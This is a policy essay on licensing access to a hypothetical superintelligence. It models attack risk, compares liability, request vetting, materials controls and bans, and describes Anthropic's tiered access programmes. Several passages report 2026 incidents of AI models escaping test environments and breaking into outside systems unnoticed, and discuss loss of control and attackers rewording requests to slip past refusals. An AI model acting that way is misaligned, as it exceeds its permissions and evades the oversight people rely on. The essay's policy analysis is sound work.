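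P includes accidents as well as attacks. Sotos imagines perhaps a million people in hospitals routinely writing genetic programs for individual patients and packaging them in viruses that can copy themselves. To keep the chance of catastrophe within ten years down to 1 percent, each person's chance of causing one would have to be below one in a billion per year. Sotos doubts that human nature allows a risk that low.

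In the model, attacks never fail, nobody learns from near misses, and E and P stay constant for centuries. Sotos treats better defences as a way to lower E, but does not model how they would develop. A model that separated attempts from successes, and did not assume that one success ends civilisation, would be more useful for decisions about licences.

### The yearly risk

Suppose that N people use the system. Let p be the chance that a given user attempts mass harm in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. A given user then causes mass harm with chance ps, and refrains or fails with chance 1 − ps. If users act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − ps)^N. The yearly risk of at least one success is therefore

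1 − (1 − ps)^N

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let p be one in ten million. Sotos reports that Cooper's earlier model used this figure for the yearly chance that any one person would release a devastating biological agent. Let s be 0.1, which is a guess. Strictly, s should be only how much the system raises the chance of success, since a licence cannot prevent attacks that would have worked without the system.

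| Users | Expected successes a year | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The median wait for a successful attack is about seven years with ten million users and about seven thousand years with ten thousand. When the risk is small, it is nearly proportional to each input, so an estimate of p that is ten times too high makes the estimated risk about ten times too high. If p were one in a billion, ten million users would produce a yearly risk of 0.1 percent.

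The row for ten thousand users assumes that licence holders are as dangerous as everybody else. Good screening would lower their p, but a scheme that determined attackers could easily enter could raise it.

### When excluding a user pays

A lower risk is not enough to justify a licence, because access is worth something to the people who lose it. Let H be the harm done by a successful attack, in dollars, and v the yearly value of one user's access. Excluding that user pays if

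psH > v

Suppose each death counts as $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use when they weigh safety rules. An attack that killed 10 million people would then do $100 trillion of harm. Multiplying this by ps, one in a hundred million, gives $1 million per user per year. Few people's access would be worth that much, even if they depended on the system for a living. If the attack killed 1,000 people, the break-even value would be only $100. Many people already pay $20 a month for a chatbot, so access to something far better would be worth much more than $100 a year, and exclusion would do more harm than good.

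With these inputs, exclusion does more good than harm if the average successful attack would kill more people than ten times the yearly value of access in dollars. If access is worth $20,000 a year, that threshold is 200,000 deaths. The case for licensing therefore depends on extreme attacks, though these can be rare. Suppose that 99 in 100 successful attacks kill 1,000 people each and the other one kills 10 million. Exclusion then breaks even if access is worth about $10,100 a year, and about $10,000 of that comes from the rare disaster.

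Ordinary crime would do much less expected harm. Suppose that one user in ten thousand tries a major fraud each year, half of them succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. Psh is then $50 per user per year. Crimes of this size would be common under open access, but they would not justify keeping an average user out.

The break-even condition does not depend on N, the number of users. If excluding one average user is worthwhile when there are ten million users, it is also worthwhile when there are ten thousand, so the calculation gives no reason to stop excluding people at that point. Taken alone, it supports either open access or a ban. A licence makes sense only if users differ and the licensor can tell which ones are less dangerous than average or would get much more value from the system. A cancer hospital, for example, might pass even the $1 million test.

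The calculation also assumes that a dollar of harm to one person cancels a dollar of benefit to another. Someone who thinks exposing strangers to mass murder is worse than denying a user a useful tool would exclude people even well below the break-even value, while someone with a strong presumption in favor of liberty would exclude them only well above it.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula treats each user's decision as independent of everyone else's, which is surely wrong. If one person destroyed a city, everyone would know it could be done, and Bostrom thinks this would make further attacks more likely. Suppose each successful attack inspires, on average, half of another. The first leads to half an attack, then a quarter, and so on, which doubles the expected total. With ten million users, the chance of at least one success in a year is still about 9.5 percent if all the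 copying comes after a first success, but expected harm doubles, and so do the break-even values, to $2 million and $200. If each success inspired one or more others on average, the expected total would keep growing until somebody cut off access or improved the defences.

Attackers might also share a method. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a recipe works for everyone who tries it, and a 90 percent chance that it works for nobody. The average s is still 0.1. With a billion users and about a hundred attempts a year, independent attempts would produce about ten successes a year, and at least one would be nearly certain. With the shared recipe, the chance of any success is about 10 percent, but if the recipe works, all hundred attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, and so is the break-even value. Yet most people would probably dread a 10 percent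 chance of a hundred disasters at once more than ten disasters every year, because a society might not recover from a hundred at once.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. If there is a 10 percent chance that p is one in a million and a 90 percent chance that it is close to zero, the average is still one in ten million. But the risk over ten years with ten million users falls from 63 percent to 10 percent, because p is probably close to zero. It would also be worth finding out which case is true before opening access fully, provided this could be done without millions of deaths.

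Dependence between attempts can also reduce harm. A failed attack may lead governments to tighten controls on materials, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

Differences between users matter much less for the total risk. If ten million people make an average of one attempt a year between them, the yearly risk is 9.5 percent when everyone is equally likely to try, and 10 percent when one person is certain to try and the rest never would. In the second case, however, excluding that person would remove all of the risk.

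### How realistic the inputs are

Nobody knows p for a weapon that does not yet exist, but two groups provide some evidence. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them. For individuals, public mass shootings offer a rough comparison. The United States has around 260 million adults and, by most counts, about a dozen or fewer such shootings a year, or roughly one for every 20 million adults. That is within about a factor of two of one in ten million. Most gunmen probably do not want to kill millions of people, which suggests a lower p. However, a remote attack would involve less danger and physical effort, which might tempt people who would never carry out a shooting.

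For attacks on computer networks, the incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that s can be high. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment and then got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into systems using only basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and that the two organisations it could reach had not noticed. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before getting into one. Anthropic estimates that each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A model that does this by mistake could also do it on request if it had no safeguards.

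The damage was small, though. The most serious impact Anthropic identified in July was access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could kill people, but none of these cases resembles an attack that kills hundreds of thousands. On the evidence so far, cyberattacks have a high s, but their H is usually too low to pass the break-even test unless attempts are very common.

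For biological weapons, by contrast, H could be enormous, because a contagious disease spreads by itself, but the evidence on s is much weaker. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that two later models were too easy to misuse in tests where they operated a computer. It also reported that they had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in these tests, but that is a long way from producing a finished weapon.

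The one-day system would be much more capable than these models, so we can infer little about its design skills from their limits. Those limits are more useful for estimating how soon a dangerous system might arrive. For the one-day system, s depends mostly on whether a user could carry out the physical steps, which require materials, equipment and enough time unobserved.

### The case for wide access

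History supports opponents of restriction in one respect. Dangerous knowledge has been available in libraries for decades, and very few people have tried to use it to kill thousands. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but it failed to cause mass deaths with biological agents, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed little more than a dozen people. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, adds that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases.

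These are good reasons to doubt that p and s are large for today's technology. They are weaker for the one-day system, because past attempts failed partly because the attackers lacked expertise that it would supply. A trend in past attacks would be little guide to the effects of a sudden change in what one person can do. Still, Aum Shinrikyo's record is a reason not to assume that a good plan leads to a working weapon.

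In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) argues that those who would restrict access bear the burden of proof and cannot meet it with hypotheticals alone. Naam thinks the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, whereas more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. The essay argues against a world with a single all-powerful AI, which is more extreme than a licence that thousands of organisations could hold, but its objection about evidence still applies to the calculations above. The most direct evidence from 2026 concerns unrequested actions by AI systems, which a user licence barely reduces, while the mass-casualty misuse that would justify a licence remains a forecast.

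Restricting access could also prevent work that would save lives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of progress into years or months. They think this progress could bring new bioweapons and drone swarms, but also medical advances that drastically extend healthy life. If v, the value of access, includes benefits to other people, it would be $1 million a year higher for a user whose work saved one life every ten years on average. That increase equals the break-even value for an attack that kills 10 million people, if attempts are independent. Few users would do that much good, and licensed researchers could do some of the same work. But a licensor who counted only what access was worth to the user would exclude too many people.

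Wide access also helps defenders. OpenAI has argued that models skilled at hacking can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the break-in that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. His company had responded to it using a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie. A company like Hugging Face would presumably get a licence for the one-day system, but a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains widely used software might not apply until after an attack.

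In the formula, better defence lowers s. Wide access only needs to lower s enough to bring psH below the value of access. For an attack that killed 10 million people, a hundredfold fall in s would reduce the break-even value from $1 million to $10,000. Wide access doesn't need to reduce the risk as much as cutting the number of users from ten million to ten thousand, which would reduce it about a thousandfold. To match that, it would have to make attacks about a thousand times less likely to succeed.

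That might be possible for software, since defenders can find a flaw and distribute the repair within hours. It is harder for disease. Sotos points out that defenders must detect an outbreak, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy before the disease takes hold. The one-day system could design the remedy in a day, but making and distributing billions of doses would take much longer, and the disease would spread in the meantime.

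## Whether other measures would work as well as a licence

Even if open access to the one-day system would do grave harm, a licence is hard to justify if a milder measure would prevent that harm. Courts in many countries apply this principle to laws that restrict people's rights, as part of a test called proportionality. The test usually requires that a restriction has a legitimate aim, that it helps to achieve that aim, that no milder measure would achieve it equally well, and that the burden is reasonable given what the restriction achieves. American courts similarly require laws that limit the most strongly protected rights to use the least restrictive means.

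The German Federal Constitutional Court applied the principle to a licence in its 1958 pharmacy judgment. Bavarian officials had refused to let a qualified pharmacist open a shop because they thought the town already had enough pharmacies. The court distinguished three kinds of restriction, from mildest to harshest: rules about how people practise an occupation, entry requirements that applicants can meet through training, and limits outside applicants' control, such as a quota. It held that lawmakers may move to a harsher kind only if they can show that a milder kind would very probably fail, and it struck down the limit on new pharmacies.

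For the one-day system, any comparison between a licence and its alternatives has to include the burdens on everybody, even people who never use the system but whom the state might have to monitor if it did not license access. But no single alternative has to work as well as a licence, since a society can use several at once.

### Punishment and liability

The mildest alternative is to let anyone use the system and act only against people who cause harm. The state can prosecute them and their victims can sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between liability and safety regulation, which constrains people before any harm occurs, depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

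Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than a licence does, because people who will have to pay for harm have a reason to act on whatever they know about the risk, including things no official could find out. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of guns. If the state can't tell whether someone who carries a gun will threaten anyone, it may do better to punish people who brandish guns than to forbid carrying them. A licensor would know similarly little about what ten million people meant to do with the one-day system. Liability loses this advantage when the authorities know more than the user does, as with an insecticide that only the state knows to be carcinogenic.

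The injurer's ability to pay points strongly the other way. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the problem into mathematics. Let x be what someone spends on care, r(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. Society wants each person to choose the x that minimises

x + r(x) × h

But someone with assets y, whom the victims sue with probability q, will minimise

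x + r(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose an accident would kill 10 million people and so do $100 trillion of harm. A user with $100,000 and an even chance of facing a lawsuit would treat this as a loss of $50,000, one two-billionth of the real figure. Courts can make up for a low q by raising damages, as Shavell (2008) notes in *liability for accidents*, but that doesn't help once the harm exceeds what the injurer owns.

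An offender is also fairly likely to avoid being caught. An outbreak is hard to trace to its source, and the offender could ask a very capable system to hide the evidence, though the provider's records would help the police.

Liability has a cost advantage because courts act only after somebody suffers harm. Shavell guesses that penalising dangerous behaviour itself would multiply the number of cases at least a thousandfold, since most of it hurts nobody. But prevention can be cheap when there is one place to put a barrier. Fencing a reservoir may cost much less than stationing police around it, whereas putting an officer in every car to stop bad driving would be far too expensive. If a superintelligence runs on a single provider's servers, controlling who can log in is more like fencing the reservoir.

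Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, and that the state should directly constrain activities with large hazards to health or the environment. Mass harm from the one-day system is clearly one of these large hazards. In the 1983 model, liability adds nothing to regulation when q or y is low enough. When injurers can pay for a good part of the harm, using both works best, and the regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need alone. The lower standard helps because the model's regulator can't see individual risks and has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for safe people and too lax for dangerous ones. A licensor could therefore require less of hospitals and large companies, which have something to lose in court, provided that the worst accident they could cause would not cost far more than they could pay.

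All of this concerns people who would rather avoid causing harm. To deter someone who wants to kill, the state has to threaten prison, and it can punish the request itself, before anyone is hurt. The penalty can be smaller if it applies to every such act, not only those that cause harm. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A fine that applies only if the harm occurs has to be more than 500 to deter the act, but a fine for every such act only has to be more than 50. The state could use the provider's records to enforce a law against asking the system for a nerve agent. But the law would not deter people who expected to die in the attack, presumably including some of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

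A society could also make the provider liable for harm its users cause, or require users to carry insurance. Shavell lists the first option, liability for a party with some control over the injurer. On the second, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums charge for expected losses in advance and spread them over time, so even an injurer who could never pay the full damages pays something for the risk. But both measures would create private licensors, because a liable provider would turn away customers it distrusted, and an applicant no insurer would cover could not log in. Nor could any company or insurer pay $100 trillion, which is close to a year's output of the world economy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends nearly the reverse of provider liability. It would protect developers from tort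 claims over their users' misuse as an incentive to join a private governance scheme.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, strongly supports liability for AI developers but wants regulators to license them as well. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes strict liability, which applies even to careful developers, for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. In some cases he would add personal criminal liability. But he writes that liability "is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public".

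### How speed weakens punishment

Punishment normally deters crime, and an arrest also stops the offender from committing the next one. The one-day system would make stopping the next crime harder. If the authorities take a week to notice a misuse and cut off the user, someone running one task at a time will have finished seven, and someone running twenty at once will have finished 140. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes in its press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach by its agents that became public in July 2026, which is enough time for the one-day system to finish about fourteen tasks in sequence.

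If a group of people needs a year to plan an attack and the police find out a week after they start, the planning is about 2 percent complete. With the one-day system, the plan has been ready for six days. The police would still have time to stop an attack that needed thirty tasks in sequence, but not a fraud that needed only one. Physical work also gives the police more time. If the attacker has to spend three weeks growing cultures, the police have two weeks left.

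Slow detection can still deter misuse, as long as people expect to get caught eventually. But to stop a series of attacks, the authorities would have to notice misuse within hours, and probably only another AI system could read the requests that fast.

### Letting the system judge each request

The one-day system could do this reading itself. Suppose it is aligned, meaning roughly that it reliably does what its designers intended, and its designers intended it to refuse seriously harmful requests instead of obeying every user. Anyone could log in, and the system would refuse the poisoner and help everyone else.

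A wrongly refused request would matter much less than a wrongly refused licence, because the person would lose help with one task rather than access to the whole system. Suppose ten million users each make a hundred requests a day, and the system wrongly refuses one in 100,000. It would make 10,000 mistakes a day, but each user would be wrongly refused only about once every three years.

Mistakenly allowing dangerous requests is harder to tolerate, because an attacker can reword a request after each refusal. If every version has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries a hundred versions has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The provider could close the account after a few dangerous requests, but this only works if the attacker can't open another. So the provider would have to know who its users are, and registration would be enough for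 that.

The more basic difficulty is that the system may not have enough information to determine what a request is for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money. They think this limitation is inherent, and compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

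A superintelligence would surely be better than today's models at guessing intentions, but if a cancer researcher and a poisoner typed the same request, it would have no basis in the words for treating them differently. It could ask who they are, which laboratory will do the work and who can vouch for them, but it would then be issuing a licence for each task.

Harmless requests can also add up to something harmful. In the phishing example, the attacker has models scan social media profiles, pick out targets and write a personal message to each. Each of these tasks could be innocent, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's software. Splitting up a job like this would lose some of the benefit of the one-day system, because the attacker would have to understand the job well enough to divide it. The people who gain most from the system's expertise are the least able to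 divide the job themselves, but they might get a weaker model without safeguards to do it for them.

The provider could look for misuse by comparing requests over time and across accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model with extensive access to people's personal information would violate least privilege, a basic principle of computer security that gives every person and program only the access they need. The information would also be worth stealing. And because people would use a superintelligence for most kinds of work, the provider would be monitoring most of what they do. A licence that covered only a few dangerous tasks might well be less intrusive.

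If the system's own rules took the place of a licence, somebody would have to write them and decide what the system should tell a quarry owner about explosives or a dissident about avoiding a censor. Those decisions would apply to every user at once. A person who fails a licence test usually gets a written refusal that they can challenge in court, whereas a government could quietly change what the system refuses, and few users would notice.

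The proposal also depends on the system being aligned, which nobody can yet guarantee. A system that explained away inconvenient evidence, as Anthropic's models did in 2026, might also explain away good evidence that a user was lying. Vetting still looks like an adequate replacement for a licence for most tasks, where one mistake does limited harm, but not for the few where everything depends on the user's purpose and a single mistake could kill thousands of people.

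### Controls on materials, machines and chips

A biological attack requires materials as well as a design. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's biological risks are best addressed when people procure those materials and suppliers screen orders. Many companies that make DNA to order already compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer.

These controls work whichever AI system produced the plan, even if it was stolen or foreign, and no user licence can do that. They also leave everyone free to use the one-day system for everything else, and they are fairly easy to enforce. Shavell observes that fire regulators tend to require things an inspector can see, such as sprinklers, and not to regulate details such as how much wood a hotel stores in its basement. A DNA order is likewise something an inspector can check, since it states a sequence and comes with a buyer and an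 address.

The one-day system would make these controls harder to maintain. It might design a sequence that resembles no known threat, spread an order over several suppliers, or find a route that needs only ordinary chemicals. It might even design a cheap machine for making DNA at home. The list of controlled materials would have to grow with each new recipe, and every addition would burden farmers, hobbyists and laboratories. Suppliers could use the system to improve their screening, but controls on materials do nothing about fraud or attacks on computer networks.

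The one-day system can finish physical tasks within a day only where laboratories and factories are ready for it. There would probably be few of these at first, and they would be expensive. A government could license them, so that anyone could ask for a design but only an approved laboratory could make it. For physical tasks, this seems worth serious consideration as a replacement for user licences.

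The system itself also needs a physical input, computing power. Aguirre compares large amounts of it to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Makers can also build controls into chips. Besides requiring a current licence to run, a chip could check its location, connect only to approved chips, or limit its speed. If that limit made the one-day system take a month over each task, misuse detected after a week would be found well before the first task was finished. But the limit would slow down legitimate users, such as hospitals, as well as poisoners. Aguirre also expects limits on computing power to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper, and perhaps less relevant as algorithms improve.

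### Stronger defences

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which often means making powerful AI more widely available and strengthening defences around whatever people might attack with it. They think the most effective protection against phishing comes from email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and training, none of which limits who can write an email. Defenders can also use AI. Google added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, which made the tools better at finding potential security flaws. If developers made models useless for this work, defenders would no longer have their help, but determined attackers would train their own.

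Much of this argument rests on premises that are assumed false in the question about the one-day system. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations must change how they work before a new technology does them much good. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, and factory owners had to redesign whole buildings to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

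Slow adoption is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A hospital has to buy better software, test it and retrain its staff, while a criminal with a laptop can start at once. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the defences against phishing evolved over decades. If the one-day system became available to everyone, attackers could use it from the first day, but many defenders would take years to adopt it. Although Narayanan and Kapoor find their evidence of slow adoption reassuring, in this case it is a reason to delay open access.

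Their warning about restrictions still applies to the one-day system. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and make a society less able to cope with ordinary abuses of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, also want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI. A licence also cannot replace vaccines or repaired software, because some attackers will always have other tools.

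### If nobody can control the system

Every measure discussed so far, including the licence, works best if people remain in control of the system. Supporters of a ban think people would lose control. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

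In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues in detail that meaningful human control of a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. He defines such control as people being able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He sees control as a contest that people would lose to a system that is faster and better at strategy. Even if the system were perfectly aligned, he argues, it would think too fast and in too complex a way for people's control to mean much. He adds that competition between companies creates constant pressure to hand over more decisions and neglect safeguards.

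Aguirre's analogy is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the company does a year's work, the executive has about a week to understand it. The staff of a licensed hospital could similarly be honest and competent and still not control the system they were using. He thinks a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it, and that whoever built the first one would not control it for long, if at all. If one running copy is enough to cause a disaster, reducing the number of users from ten million to ten thousand does very little to prevent one.

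*Control Inversion* recommends no policy, but Aguirre's earlier essay proposes an international agreement with hard limits on computing power. The limits would start at 10²⁷ total operations for the training and running that contribute to any model's output, and 10²⁰ operations per second while the model runs.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want US law to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders had earlier drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in March 2026, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress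 passed laws to protect the public from AI.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Other advanced AI development would pause until the agency had set rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The one-day system plainly meets the first definition, so nobody could get a licence to use it. Some models already on sale arguably meet it too, which would make the ban much broader than its name suggests. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, and the bill had not become law by early December.

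Some critics think the danger itself is poorly defined. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find that even people who write extensively about loss of control do not first define control or say exactly what people would lose. Aguirre's five requirements partly answer this criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner told it to hurry would fail at that stage. They see a system that behaves well only until it has power as an engineering problem, and note that AI also helps to detect deception.

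The agent incidents of 2026 weaken this reassurance, because some of them went unnoticed for months, but they do not show that a superintelligence is impossible to control. A ban would also give up every benefit of the system, and it would have to hold worldwide. Sanders and Casar recognise the second problem, and their bill would make international agreements and export controls US policy.

Whether a ban is proportionate depends on whether people can control the system. If they can, a ban is more restrictive than necessary, but if they can't, a user licence does not count as a milder alternative because it would not prevent the harm. Since nobody yet knows which is true, it makes sense to require good evidence of control before discussing user licences. At the top tier of Aguirre's proposed licences for developers, a company would likewise have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and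 controllability before it began development.

### What is left for a licence to do

If the system passes that test, the relevant comparison is between the other measures alone and the same measures plus a licence. Suppose vetting stops nine in ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, controls on materials stop nine in ten of the rest, and better defences stop half of what remains. One in 200 of the original attacks would still succeed. For an attack that would kill 10 million people, the break-even value of access falls from $1 million a year to $5,000, so someone whose access is worth $20,000 a year should keep it.

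These figures are guesses, and they assume that each measure works just as well after the previous one has failed. That is optimistic, because an attacker who gets past the vetting can use the system to deceive the DNA supplier. If controls on materials then stop only half of the remaining attacks, one in 40 succeeds and the break-even value is $25,000, which means the same person should now lose access.

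Because the answer depends so heavily on guesses, a licence for all uses of the system is hard to defend as necessary. A licence only for the tasks that could kill on this scale is much easier to defend, since it would not affect most people's access. Even Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in licensing specific dangerous uses of AI. They credit the threat of losing a licence with restraining the makers of self-driving cars.

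| Measure | Where it works best | Main weakness with the one-day system | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment and liability | Accidents by users who can pay | Some attackers can't pay, escape or expect to die, and detection is slow | People who cause harm |
| Provider liability and compulsory insurance | Moderate harm by users with few assets | The worst harm exceeds anyone's assets, and companies become licensors | Customers, through prices and refusals |
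| Vetting of each request | Requests that are plainly harmful | Hidden purposes, divided tasks and doubtful alignment | All users, through monitoring |
| Controls on materials and laboratories | Biological and chemical attacks | New recipes avoid the lists, and network attacks need no materials | Scientists, suppliers and hobbyists |
| Speed limits on chips | Misuse that takes days to detect | The system loses much of its value | All users |
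| Stronger defences | Attacks from any source, especially on software | Defenders adopt new tools more slowly than attackers | Taxpayers and owners of vulnerable systems |
| User licence | Misuse by people whom screening can identify | Many wrong refusals, and little protection from the system itself | People without a licence |
| Ban | Loss of control | It must hold worldwide | Everyone who would have benefited |

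## What the licence covers and who qualifies

If a licence covers only the few tasks that could kill very large numbers of people, somebody has to decide which requests need a licence and who may make them. These decisions affect each other, because a licence that few people need can have a much stricter test than one that everybody needs.

### The whole system, a field or a task

A whole-system licence is like a driving licence, in that one permission covers every use. A field licence covers one subject, such as biology or network security, and leaves everyone free to use the system for other subjects. A task licence covers a single job, such as designing one vaccine, and expires when that job is finished.

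The whole-system licence is the easiest to run, since the provider only has to check users when they log in. A field licence also needs a way to recognise which field each request belongs to. A task licence needs a judgement about each job, which gets expensive. If ten million users each made a hundred requests a day, and only one request in 100,000 needed a task licence, the licensor would get 10,000 applications a day. At an hour per application, that would take 1,250 reviewers working eight hours a day. If each decision took a week, anyone who needed a task licence could also no longer get the work done within a day.

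*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, puts small open models in Tier 1, for students and the general public, and more capable models in Tier 2, for identified researchers and businesses. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which vetted organisations would use through a service that logs every use and can end anyone's access.

Four axes determine a system's tier:

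- Capability. Assessors would look at the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests, and tests of dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons. The dangerous abilities should count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- Autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only responds to prompts. At level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed.
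- The domain. Biological design, defence and critical infrastructure, for example, call for a higher tier.
- Declared purpose and demonstrated safety, including whether the safeguards survive attempts to train them away.

Each axis gives a number from 1 to 3, and the system's tier is the highest of the four:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore can't get a powerful system into Tier 1 by calling it educational. But the rule is sensitive to scores that are too high. If assessors independently scored each axis too high 5 percent of the time, up to about 19 percent of systems would be placed in too high a tier.

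The larger problem is that the tiers sort systems rather than uses, so the one-day system would go into Tier 3 on capability alone. A pupil who wanted help with an essay would need the same vetting as a virologist, or would have to use a much weaker model. Toh and Jain also say little about the vetting. They mention legitimate need and organisational responsibility, but not what evidence of either an applicant should produce. They acknowledge that restricting the best systems concentrates capability in fewer hands. They also set a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules, and the one-day system might well exceed it.

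One way to rescue the scheme is to treat two versions of the system, one that refuses requests for help with dangerous biology and one that doesn't, as separate systems. The version that refuses could then go into a lower tier. AI companies already sell their models in roughly this way.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic began restricting a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to chosen users on 7 April 2026. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic thought general release would help attackers too much, so it gave the model only to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

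In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on the software of most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic was mostly selecting for a high value of access, v in the earlier break-even rule, although partners also had to meet security requirements. It could not go on choosing partners by hand for long, because it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such capabilities.

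A week later the company released Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic explained that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI programs called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The newest pair, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), works the same way.

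Organisations now apply for Mythos through two verified access programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. These work as field licences but have no legal force. Each programme lifts only the safeguards for its own field, so a security researcher who asks the model about virology is blocked just as any other user would be.

### How the cyber programme admits people

In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are unusually specific:

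| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
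| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

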